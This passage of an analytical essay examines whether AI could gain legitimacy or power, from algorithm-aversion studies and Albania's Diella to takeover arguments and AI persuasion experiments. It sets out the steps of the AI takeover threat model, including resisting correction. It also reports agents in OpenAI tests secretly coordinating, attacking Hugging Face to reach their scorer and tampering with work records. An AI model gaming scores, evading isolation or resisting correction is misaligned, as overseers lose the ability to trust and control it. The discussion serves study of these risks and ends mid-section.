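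The example depends on what an appeal involves. If a tribunal decides each disputed claim afresh, it doesn't need to know how the algorithm reached its answer, and the officials' letters may lose their advantage. The first step of Danaher's argument may also be too strict. English juries give no reasons, yet their verdicts bind people. Jeffrey points out that a large scientific body may have no single member who understands everything behind its conclusions. If a decision is illegitimate whenever nobody can follow all of it, much of government by humans is illegitimate too. But most adults can imagine themselves on a jury and know roughly what happens there, and they have no similar understanding of a neural network.

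### Taking an algorithm's advice

Psychologists have tested whether people will use an algorithm's answers when those answers are better than their own. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to forecast how well business students would do, using facts from the students' applications. A statistical model forecast the same thing. People then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or on a human's. In the first experiment, roughly two-thirds of the people who had not seen the model's results chose the model, compared with about a quarter of those who had. The model was more accurate than the human forecasters, but people quickly lost confidence in it after seeing it make mistakes, and they were more forgiving of human mistakes.

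Four years later, in the weight-guessing study by Logg, Minson and Moore, people preferred the algorithm. They moved their own guesses about 45 per cent of the way towards its supposed estimates, compared with 30 per cent for other people's. The researchers found a similar preference when people predicted the ranking of pop songs and how attracted one person would be to another.

These results can be reconciled. The people in the weight-guessing study had not seen the algorithm fail, and they were free to ignore its advice. Dietvorst and his colleagues had asked people to let the model's forecasts replace a human's. People may welcome advice from an algorithm but still refuse to put it in charge.

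Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested something close to this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). About a third of people chose to rely on a model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and about three-quarters chose to when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale. In another experiment, people were almost as willing to use the model when they could change a forecast by 2 points as when they could change it by 10. An adjustment of 2 points hardly protects anyone from a bad forecast, so people seem to have wanted some part in the decision more than protection. A government could exploit this by giving officials only a trivial power to amend an AI system's decisions.

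In a meta-analysis, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025), Qin, Lu and colleagues combined 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. They found that people prefer AI to humans when they think the AI is more capable at the task and don't think the task calls for attention to someone's individual circumstances. If either condition is missing, people tend to prefer a human. This fits much of the earlier disagreement, and it suggests that an AI system will have more trouble winning acceptance for decisions about a particular family's benefits than for spotting fraud in a million transactions. Aversion based on doubts about ability should fade as systems improve, but people who want individual attention may still prefer a human.

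Being willing to take the advice does not guarantee a good result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the human was the better of the two and to worsen them when the AI was. So a rule that a person must always have the last word may reassure the public but lead to more mistakes. Similarly, the more accurate partner in the experiments by Mahmoodi and colleagues did worse by listening too much to the other.

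### Whether people accept AI in government

Unlike guesses about weights, a government's decisions bind other people, who never agreed to the method. *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich, 2020) reports an online experiment in which 572 people each read about EU decisions made by politicians alone, by an AI system alone, or by both together. They then judged how far citizens could influence the decisions, how good the process was, and how good the results would be.

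People thought citizens had the most influence when politicians acted alone. They rated the process and the results about as highly when politicians worked with AI as when politicians acted alone, so including AI did little harm to legitimacy but didn't make the process seem any better. They tended to see AI acting alone as illegitimate.

AI can put people off even in a supporting role. For *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025) told 1,850 people in Germany about public discussions in which either AI or humans would do jobs such as moderating. People were less willing to join the discussions that used AI and expected them to be worse. Perhaps people who want the government to hear them feel that talking to a machine doesn't count. If so, leaving the final decision to politicians won't satisfy them.

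Support for government by AI varies widely with how the survey question is worded. In 2019 IE University in Madrid asked Europeans about letting an AI make important decisions about running their country, and 25 per cent were in favour. In 2021 it asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about cutting the number of national MPs and giving those seats to an algorithm. Among Europeans, 51 per cent were in favour, ranging from 66 per cent in Spain to less than a third in Britain, where 69 per cent were against. Support probably didn't double in two years. The second proposal also meant fewer politicians, which many respondents may have liked more than the algorithm. Outside Europe, 75 per cent of Chinese respondents supported the idea and 60 per cent of Americans opposed it.

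Pew avoided this problem in a June 2025 survey of 5,023 American adults by asking whether AI should have a big role, a small role or no role in various tasks. About six in ten said it should have no role in deciding how to govern the country, but about seven in ten would give it at least a small role in detecting fraud in government benefit claims.

On the whole, the evidence shows that people accept AI in government under some conditions. They accept it more readily when they think it is good at the job, when the job doesn't call for personal attention, and when humans keep some control. Support for letting AI govern by itself is much lower, except when a survey is worded to suggest that the alternative is more politicians. Nearly all of this evidence is about hypothetical arrangements, though, and people might come to depend on a real system without anyone asking whether they accept it.

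### Albania's AI "minister"

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a computer program called Diella would be a minister. Diella had begun that January as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's website for public services. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* carried his promise that Diella would manage and award all public contracts for which companies bid, and that the process would be completely free of corruption. The government gave no details of who would oversee Diella. Some Albanians replied on social media that even Diella would become corrupt in Albania.

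Rama's case for Diella relied on its having no interests of its own, and hardly at all on its intelligence. According to *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026), in the Greek newspaper ΤΑ ΝΕΑ, he told the New York Times in January 2026 that technology has no friends, doesn't accept coffee and isn't afraid of reprisals. He called Albania a country of cousins, where completely fair dealing is difficult. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse thought people wanted this kind of disinterested decision-maker.

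Diella has no cousins, but whoever controls the data it works from could still favour their own. AKSHI, the state agency that built Diella and will run it, is at the centre of a criminal investigation. *OCCRP*, an Albanian summary of work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, says that prosecutors suspect the agency's head and her deputy of rigging tenders for a criminal group, with bribes that included wine boxes full of cash. The owner of a rival company said that men had put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless his firm withdrew complaints about more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. The authorities have ordered the seizure of over €40 million in assets. At the time of the report, no court had convicted anyone, and the contracts for Diella were not among those under suspicion.

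In its first year, Diella seems to have decided very little. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* (Pérez, 2026) reported that its role in tenders was still in development. A later video message in Diella's name, reproduced in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, described the reform of public purchasing as a new task. The achievements it listed were on e-Albania: more than 3 million exchanges with citizens and help with over 160,000 officially sealed documents. These are the government's own figures, and they describe clerical work more than ministerial work. It is not yet known whether companies that lose a contract would accept Diella's decision.

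Diella has prompted two court cases. Anila Bisha, the actress whose face and voice it uses, sued for €1 million, saying she had agreed to appear as a website assistant, not as a minister. According to ΤΑ ΝΕΑ, a Tirana court refused to suspend Diella but allowed her case to go ahead. In the other case, 39 opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the parts of two presidential decrees that mention Diella. They argued that the president had invented a new kind of ministry and ignored the rules for appointing ministers.

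The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. Radio Nacional, in *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), explains that the decrees made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", Diella, but did not make it a member of the cabinet. In the court's view, Diella is a data-processing tool with no legal personality or capacity to act independently, so the rules on who may be a minister do not apply to it. Two judges disagreed and would have struck out the passages, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

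The ruling was largely about whether the court could hear the case, so it doesn't settle what Diella may do to tenders in future. But the court's statement of 8 October, printed in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026), says that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. The full judgment adds that public bodies must keep AI under human supervision and be able to suspend it, and that the body or official who holds a power by law stays responsible for how they use AI to exercise it.

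That gives Diella no formal authority, but it could still gain real authority. If it ranks the bids and an official signs the contracts, the official is legally responsible for each contract. But if he had 500 rankings to approve in a week, spending five minutes on each would take him more than 40 hours.

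## The argument that a smarter AI would still lack power

Diella can do only what Albanian officials let it do. Predictions of an AI takeover concern a system that gains power nobody meant to give it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the usual reasoning roughly as follows.

1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so an AI's goals may clash with theirs.
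2. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to keep running, gather resources and stop anyone from changing the goal.
3. An AI that can improve its own design may quickly become far more intelligent than people.
4. When people notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it, it will resist.
5. A superintelligence would plan, predict and persuade so much better than people that they could not regain control.

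The taunt is a reply to the fifth step. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) states that step's assumption that a sufficiently intelligent system would plausibly be more powerful than humanity and able to dominate it if it wanted to. Objectors point out that hardly anyone would believe this of a sufficiently intelligent person.

### Patel's version

Dwarkesh Patel's essay *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026) starts from a conversation in which somebody asked him what intelligence is. Patel recalls saying that it was the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, and the other person showed him what that definition implied.

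1. On this definition, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin are the most intelligent people alive, and Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. But nobody pictures a superintelligence as a more extreme Trump.
2. If intelligence means skill with abstract ideas instead, the people who have most of it don't rule. Physicists are not running the world.
3. Power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work together. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives him authority.
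4. AI systems are becoming smarter through training on valuable tasks such as coding, which has no strong connection with power. It is therefore likelier that automated firms will outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways than that a single AI will outthink everyone.

The definition can be defended against the example of Stalin. A fair comparison of two people's ability to achieve goals would give them the same resources to start with, just as a fair chess match gives both players a queen. Stalin got an atomic bomb without being able to design one because he could order physicists to do it. With equal resources, he might have done well in party politics and badly almost everywhere else. But if the definition assumes equal resources, it can't be used to predict a takeover, because an AI and the governments it would have to defeat don't start with equal resources.

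Patel also suggests that extreme power may be less closely related to abstract intelligence than to height. But heading a large Swedish company was more closely related to intelligence than to height. Good evidence supports his broader point that the cleverest people mostly don't rule.

Patel accepts that an AI could seek power and that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. He doubts only that current training produces those skills and drives. But companies also pay for selling, negotiating and managing, and an AI trained to do those jobs well would be closer to the kind of ability he thinks matters.

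### What intelligence alone does not supply

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, questions the same step in more detail. Intelligence helps people gain power, but so do money, social standing, allies and a reputation for trustworthiness, and an AI may start with none of these. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) distinguishes the prediction that whoever has more control today will have an even larger share tomorrow from the prediction that whoever is more intelligent today will have more control tomorrow, even if somebody else starts with more of everything else. A takeover by an AI that starts with only its intelligence requires the second prediction to be true, and Grace knows of no reason to expect that.

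Grace notices that many people who get rich or famous through cognitive ability do so by displaying it, as novelists and comedians do. Engineers and scientists, who use theirs to make decisions about the world, less often become very rich or famous. If intelligence were very useful for strategy, using it strategically should bring at least as much money or fame as displaying it. Grace allows that the pattern may only reflect which fields give most of the rewards to a few winners. That seems likely, since a comedian can sell the same joke to millions of people, while an engineer has to design each bridge separately.

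An AI would also have trouble saving money. A person who does twice as much work as her colleagues can ask for a raise and invest the money, but an AI's owner would normally keep whatever it earned. Grace thinks an AI might still gain some influence, for example by writing advertisements that sell the product and also slightly favour its own aims.

*AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023) argues that other people would be the main obstacle to a smarter AI gaining power. Adam Elkus uses "friction", the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for everything that goes wrong when a plan is carried out. Putin, for example, invaded Ukraine on poor intelligence from informants, spies and officers who told him what he wanted to hear. Elkus complains that in stories of AI takeover only humans meet friction, while the AI's bribes and threats work as planned. Real people cheat the systems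 that manage them. Uber and Lyft drivers have colluded to trick the companies' software into raising fares, and much of the data an AI would use to study people is fake.

Elkus also asks why expert American public health bodies could not get people to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic, which was surely easier than conquering humanity. This example also counts against his argument. If Americans would not cooperate against a virus, they might not cooperate against an AI either. Nor would the AI need everyone's obedience, just as a fraudster can live well if one person in ten thousand replies. Elkus acknowledges that his arguments do not decisively refute the takeover scenarios.

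The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide intelligence into capability and power, in a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, which is broader than getting one's way with other people. A beaver that builds a dam has some power in this sense. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* explains that people who expect a dangerous superintelligence tend to treat a more capable model as inevitably more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions, incentives and regulations determine whether capability turns into power.

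The newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A program that became ten times better at diagnosis would still need permission to prescribe drugs.

These limits last only as long as people maintain them. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid progress in AI, argues in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, that the least cautious users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals were slow to approve AI tools for predicting sepsis, but in a survey the group cites, 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without their institutions' involvement. The group also expects AI companies to use a superintelligence to persuade officials to cut red tape. Asking a chatbot for a second opinion gives it far less power than control of a hospital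 would, but it shows that people can work around a formal limit that is still in place. Narayanan and Kapoor say their view is partly a recommendation and that the limits should be external.

### Whether a superintelligence would want power

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, doubts that a superintelligence would try to take over. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, his 2019 Scientific American essay with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argues that intelligence by itself produces no drive to dominate, any more than horns do. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024, LeCun said that evolution gave this drive to social species such as baboons, chimpanzees and humans, but not to orangutans, which live mostly alone and which he considers almost as clever as we are. In his view, an AI would have the drive only if somebody built it in.

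He also expects people to be able to defend themselves. According to *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025), which reconstructs his reasoning in that interview, breakthroughs will spread through the industry too quickly for anybody to keep a decisive lead, and each person's AI assistant will block manipulative messages from other systems like a spam filter. This defense would work well against a single rogue system but badly if the assistants had the same faults as the systems they were meant to stop, which is possible if a few companies train most of both.

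The usual reply to LeCun is the second step of the takeover argument. A system can have a use for power without any desire to dominate, just as a firm may buy its sole supplier only to secure its deliveries. But that use may not justify the effort of getting power. Grace points out that controlling the universe would help her find romance, yet trying to get control of it would still be a ridiculous way to look for a partner. Whether an AI should attempt a takeover depends on how hard it would be. If it would take almost no effort, even a weak reason is enough, so LeCun's argument should do little to reassure someone who already believes that a superintelligence could easily overpower everyone.

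LeCun has also said that the cleverest people are not the ones who want to dominate others. If he is right, that weakens Patel's evidence. Physicists may lack power as much because they don't want it as because they can't get it, and their example would then not apply to a system with their ability and a politician's ambition.

### The comparison with other animals

Yudkowsky thinks that comparisons between people are misleading. On a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, Einstein and a village idiot are almost at the same point, even though the difference between them is what we think of when we hear the word "intelligence". If human minds are nearly identical, small differences in luck or ambition may easily outweigh differences in intelligence in determining who has power. A superintelligence might be as far above us as we are above chimpanzees, whose survival now depends largely on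 what humans decide.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that intelligence is not well defined across species and that nobody can measure it on a single scale. The AI Futures Project answers that there may be no fact about whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew. It adds that nobody could predict much about Mozart or the shrew without knowing this.

The comparison also exposes a gap in Patel's third step. Humans cleared the forests even though no chimpanzee ever recognised a human as wiser, trusted one or accepted one as its ruler. Authority and trust matter to someone who needs other people's help, and the loggers needed help from each other but not from the chimpanzees. An AI differs from the loggers for as long as it depends on people to generate its electricity and make its chips.

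Grace's first objection to the comparison itself is that greater intelligence often brings no control at all. Elephants are much cleverer than gnats but do not rule them. This example is weaker than it seems, because elephants want nothing that gnats have. But humans do want to be rid of rats and mosquitoes and have mostly failed, so a large lead in intelligence is not always enough even when there is a motive.

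Her second objection is that people are far from identical. In chess, about 2,000 rating points separate the best players from the worst, while rough guesses for the gap between random moves and amateur play range from 400 to 2,800. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten times as much. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997, so they took about four decades to cross the human range. However, chess ratings reflect practice as well as intelligence. Two equally clever people could be a thousand points apart because one has studied the game since childhood, so the ratings show that people's performance varies widely, but not that their brains do.

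### Culture instead of individual intelligence

Another explanation for human dominance over animals relies less on individual intelligence. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an ordinary American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean because millions of people made discoveries and passed them on, and because banks and communications let strangers cooperate. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people had brains much like ours but very little power over nature.

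*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, supports this account. They gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantity and cause, but far better on social tasks, such as copying a solution that somebody had shown them. Adults would have beaten the apes at everything, but adults have had years to learn from other people.

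If culture made humans powerful, then an AI slightly cleverer than one person should not be able to outdo a civilisation. The Manhattan Project took around a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. Grace infers that an AI which outperformed every individual scientist might greatly speed up one research project without making human researchers obsolete everywhere.

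Intelligence still matters under this explanation. Chimpanzees brought up in human homes don't learn to read or build radios, so some difference in brains must allow humans to accumulate culture. An AI trained on a large part of what people have written also begins with much of that culture. It would lack whatever people learn only by working beside each other, and it would need permission to use much of the rest, such as factories. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing knowledge and at coordinating. If so, the cultural explanation makes a sudden takeover by a single system less likely, but it doesn't weaken the position of AI systems as a whole.

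### Beyond the human range

Range restriction is another reason not to infer too much from the weak link among people, since humans may cover only a small part of the possible range of intelligence. Suppose that intelligence and power have a correlation of 0.27, as intelligence and leadership do, and that each extra unit of intelligence always adds the same amount of power. If intelligence varied ten times as much and everything else stayed the same, the correlation would rise to

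(0.27 × 10) / √((0.27 × 10)² + 1 − 0.27²) ≈ 0.94.

Intelligence would almost completely determine who had power in the wider population, but someone who studied only the narrower one would think it hardly mattered.

The calculation shows that a correlation that is weak among humans could be strong over a wider range, but it gives no reason to expect that it would be. The relationship might be curved, as it is in Simonton's model and in the data on pay.

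An AI would also differ from people in ways other than intelligence. Suppose an AI's intelligence is 10 standard deviations above the human average, which raises its expected power by 2.7 standard deviations. If having no money, legal rights or allies lowers its power by 3 standard deviations (an invented figure), its expected power is 0.3 standard deviations below the average person's. It would need an intelligence lead of more than 11 standard deviations to match the average person.

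Even the phrase "10 standard deviations" is doubtful. IQ scores rank people against other people, and the smartest of eight billion would be only about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean. Except at particular tasks, there is no scale for measuring how much smarter a machine is than that person.

How much extra intelligence helps depends heavily on the task. Grace notes that no amount of intelligence lets a player beat a competent human at noughts and crosses, and that chaotic systems such as the weather limit how far ahead anyone can predict. There is more room for improvement in a contest, where a player only has to be better than the opponent. Politics involves both prediction and competition. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI won't do much better than trained teams of people with simple software at forecasting events such as elections, because they believe such teams already come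 close to the best forecast the data allow. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are wrong about either, the limits on human politicians will be a poor guide to the limits on AI.

### Social skill as part of intelligence

Patel contrasts "galaxy brain scheming" with the ability to win trust. In *The Power of Intelligence* (2007), Yudkowsky mocks people who make this kind of contrast for talking "as if charisma resided in the kidneys, rather than the brain". Guessing what a listener fears, choosing which ally to approach first and knowing when to keep quiet all require thinking. If intelligence tests don't measure these skills, the weak correlation between test scores and leadership underestimates how much cognitive ability matters.

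Some people expect persuasion to be a part of intelligence that AI develops early. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who expected AI to become superhumanly persuasive well before it was superhuman in general. It also quotes Yudkowsky saying that a superintelligent AI "could be super persuasive", and describes the idea that an AI that understood people perfectly could gain vast power just by sending emails.

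Social skill is certainly part of the mind, but the reply goes too far if it counts every trait that wins followers as intelligence. Courage and persistence also depend on the brain, but neither is skill at reasoning, learning or solving problems. If they count as intelligence, the intelligent are powerful by definition, as they were when Callicles added courage and success to what he meant by "wiser". Some of what makes people persuasive is also outside their heads. A bishop and an actor who give the same sermon equally well will not have the same effect on a congregation.

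Whether training can produce the skill matters more for predicting what AI will do than what the skill is called. Patel has already accepted that training could produce it. He can still argue that skill at winning trust does not guarantee trust, particularly when listeners know they are dealing with a machine and have been warned about it.

### Comparing groups with groups

Patel uses the work of the economist Garett Jones to explain why it matters that his automated firms are groups. In *National IQ and National Productivity* (2011), Jones reports that 30 extra points of IQ are associated with about 30 per cent higher wages for a person, but 30 extra points of average IQ are associated with about 700 per cent higher wages for a country. Jones thinks that clever people benefit their neighbours because they save more, cooperate more and can run complicated production processes in which a single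 mistake ruins the product. Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire.

A strong national correlation does not show that any of this happens. If each person's income depended only on their own ability and a lot of luck, the luck would cancel out across a country of millions. Average ability and average income could then be almost perfectly correlated even though nobody gained from having a clever neighbour. The difference between 30 and 700 per cent is better evidence, since averaging cannot produce it. But richer countries also have better schools, food and medicine, which raise test scores, so some of the 700 per cent must be the effect of wealth on scores.

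The IQ data are also poor. Much of this research uses figures that Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen published in *IQ and the Wealth of Nations* (2002). They had no test results for 104 of their 185 countries and filled the gaps with estimates from neighbouring ones. They put the average for sub-Saharan Africa below 70. In a 2010 systematic review, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues put it at about 82 and doubted that the tests measured the same thing there as in Europe. International school tests have better samples and also predict economic growth, but they measure schooling as well as intelligence. Jones may be right that one person's intelligence benefits others, but the figure of 700 per cent does not reliably measure how much.

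Studies of small groups disagree about how much a group's success depends on its members' intelligence. Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) tested 699 people in groups of two to five and found that some groups did better than others at many different tasks. A group's performance was only weakly related to its members' average intelligence, and groups did better when members took turns speaking and were good at reading other people's feelings. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) ran similar experiments and found that the members' IQs explained most of their groups' success.

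Nobody could have built an atomic bomb alone, so there is a case for comparing groups even without national IQ scores or these experiments. Comparing groups also makes evidence about lone human geniuses less relevant to AI. A reader replying to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that thousands of nearly identical copies of one system, each with a physicist's understanding and a politician's feel for people, could pursue shared goals in ways that no human genius can. National IQ averages don't help answer whether AI copies would cooperate that well.

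Grace observes that people will have AI tools of their own, so an AI should be compared with a human organisation that has the latest software. She thinks the result depends largely on how much total thinking each side can do and how much of the AI's thinking goes into seeking power. Systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann could not take over the world, but systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could.

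Corporations can already do far more than any individual, and they pursue goals most people don't share. Grace rewrites the takeover argument with corporations in place of AI and finds that it seems to prove too much, since corporations cause harm but have not taken over the world. She considers one possible explanation, that corporations are made of people, who can restrain them. An employee can refuse an order, leak a document or resign. Patel's automated firms would have few employees or none, so if he is right about how AI will compete, one of the usual restraints on corporate power would disappear.

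Such a firm would only need people to buy what it sells, not to accept it as a superior. Its owners might gain most of the resulting power, and *Misalignment or misuse?* warns that control of very advanced AI could give a few people enough power to take over. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen also sees the basic danger as the power that superintelligence would confer, whether or not it escaped anyone's control. He thinks people who find a rogue AI implausible have wrongly dismissed the wider risk because of that.

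However, AI can gain power without people losing it. Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that even a proof that AI systems will gain vast power would not establish that people will lose theirs. People who depend on an automated firm for their food could still have power over it if they could buy from a rival or if a court could break it up. They would have much less if every rival had closed and the court could not shut the firm down without leaving them hungry.

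## Which of these obstacles an AI would face

Until 2025, people arguing about AI and power had to rely on comparisons with physicists, chimpanzees and corporations. We now have some direct evidence about AI systems, including good evidence on persuasion and one large case of AI agents working together, but hardly any on whether people would obey an AI when they disagreed with it.

### Copies instead of allies

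An AI differs most from a clever person in that it may need fewer allies. The navigator has to win over other people, but an AI might be able to run more copies of itself instead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that copying could make AIs far more numerous than people as well as more powerful.

Whether copies of an AI can replace allies depends on what the copies are trying to do. In the model of ruling coalitions, Three, Four and Five threw out Ten because he needed an ally and nobody could trust him. Suppose Ten is ten copies of one program, each with a power of 1, and that they act as one. The three people can still throw the program out by 12 to 10. But if it starts three more copies first, it has 13 of the 25 points and no longer needs anyone's trust, so people who see this coming have a reason to act early.

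Now suppose the thirteen copies have separate aims and very slightly unequal power. Together they still outweigh the people, but they can't rule as a group, because seven of them could later throw out the other six. Those seven could then rely on each other. Three members of nearly equal power are safe together, but a group of four, five or six is not, because three of its members could throw out the rest. In a group of seven, three are too weak to do this, and any four, five or six who threw out the others would then split in the same way. At least six of the thirteen copies would therefore be foolish to join the plot.

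Identical programs can easily have different aims. Two copies of a legal program may work for opposite sides in a lawsuit. Copies that are all trying to increase one company's steel sales share an aim, but they compete if each is trying to get the highest score for itself.

Copying an AI also adds intelligence more reliably than it adds power, because a new copy comes with no soldiers, money or followers. If everyone ignores the AI's advice, making a thousand copies of it doesn't give it any more authority.

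### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out a task by taking a series of actions) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing them on hacking tasks. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a single research model.

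OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. It used AI to sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned learning about the scorer or getting access to it, 89 mentioned solutions or records of other attempts, 66 mentioned wider access to computers or accounts, and 21 mentioned helping the other agents. METR did not have time to check these figures closely.

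The agents divided up the work. One sent out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work traceable to it. The agents also developed rules for reserving a job or vetoing a plan. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing but might help the rest. That is more than we would expect from rivals who each cared only about their own score, although several of those that took the risk had reasoned that their own chances were already gone. One agent promised to take part, tried to put it off for two hours, and seems to have given in when another pressed it. Coordination sometimes broke down, as when an agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

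A human conspiracy of this size would probably leak. If each of 700 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing and reporting the plan, the chance that nobody would report it is less than one in a thousand. If 700 copies of an AI had the same 1 per cent chance but always made the same choice, the chance of no report would be 99 per cent. The real agents fell between these two cases. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and METR describes one that stayed out because it judged the activity malicious. But of the 533 agents already on the message board when the attack took off, more than 90 per cent soon joined.

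This is evidence that copies can coordinate on a large scale without anyone telling them to. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in METR's account suggests that they sought authority over people. The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents at once, perhaps a third of the tasks were impossible, and a researcher told METR that the agents' training had included some collaboration. One of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence, still calls the incident "a major warning shot".

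### Recognition and trust

An AI can prove its ability faster than a navigator can. If a thousand copies each answer a hundred questions that people can check, perhaps within a day, the 100,000 answers are evidence about every copy of that version. But people can't agree on how to mark answers to moral and political questions, so an AI would find it as hard as anyone else to prove its ability there.

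A record is weaker evidence if the candidate might have altered it. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's data showed an interest in tampering with the records of their own work, and about 7 per cent succeeded on a small scale. As far as METR could tell, the agents meant to fool the scorer rather than people. But this could still mislead people, because they use scores to decide how far to trust a system.

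Second opinions are also harder to get. Goldman's point about followers applies fully to copies, because a copy that would make the same mistake adds nothing by agreeing. METR had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, to read more than a thousand long transcripts. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. A patient who distrusts her surgeon can see another who trained elsewhere, but someone who distrusts an AI and tries a rival company's will find it hard to know whether the two share a fault.

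### Persuading people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against increasingly skilled human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted about something unrelated.

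| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. They could also win up to £1,000, on top of a bonus for each conversation. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. No individual human had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

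Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It replied in less than a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the total number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. People were almost as likely to think a persuader had lied when the claims were accurate as when they were not.

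The AI therefore won by being faster, and its individual arguments may not have been better. The distinction matters little to someone trying to get their way, and a human can't match the AI's speed by studying harder. Speed might help the AI much less in a spoken debate, where both sides have the same number of minutes.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat. Canvassers whose firm had collected for the charity for seven years raised it by 7 pence.

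Much of this effect wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the policies again. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months after the first. The experiments also involved paid volunteers talking to strangers about matters that cost them at most £1. A politician whom voters have known for years might do better against the AI than a debater they have never met.

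### Changing an opinion and winning obedience

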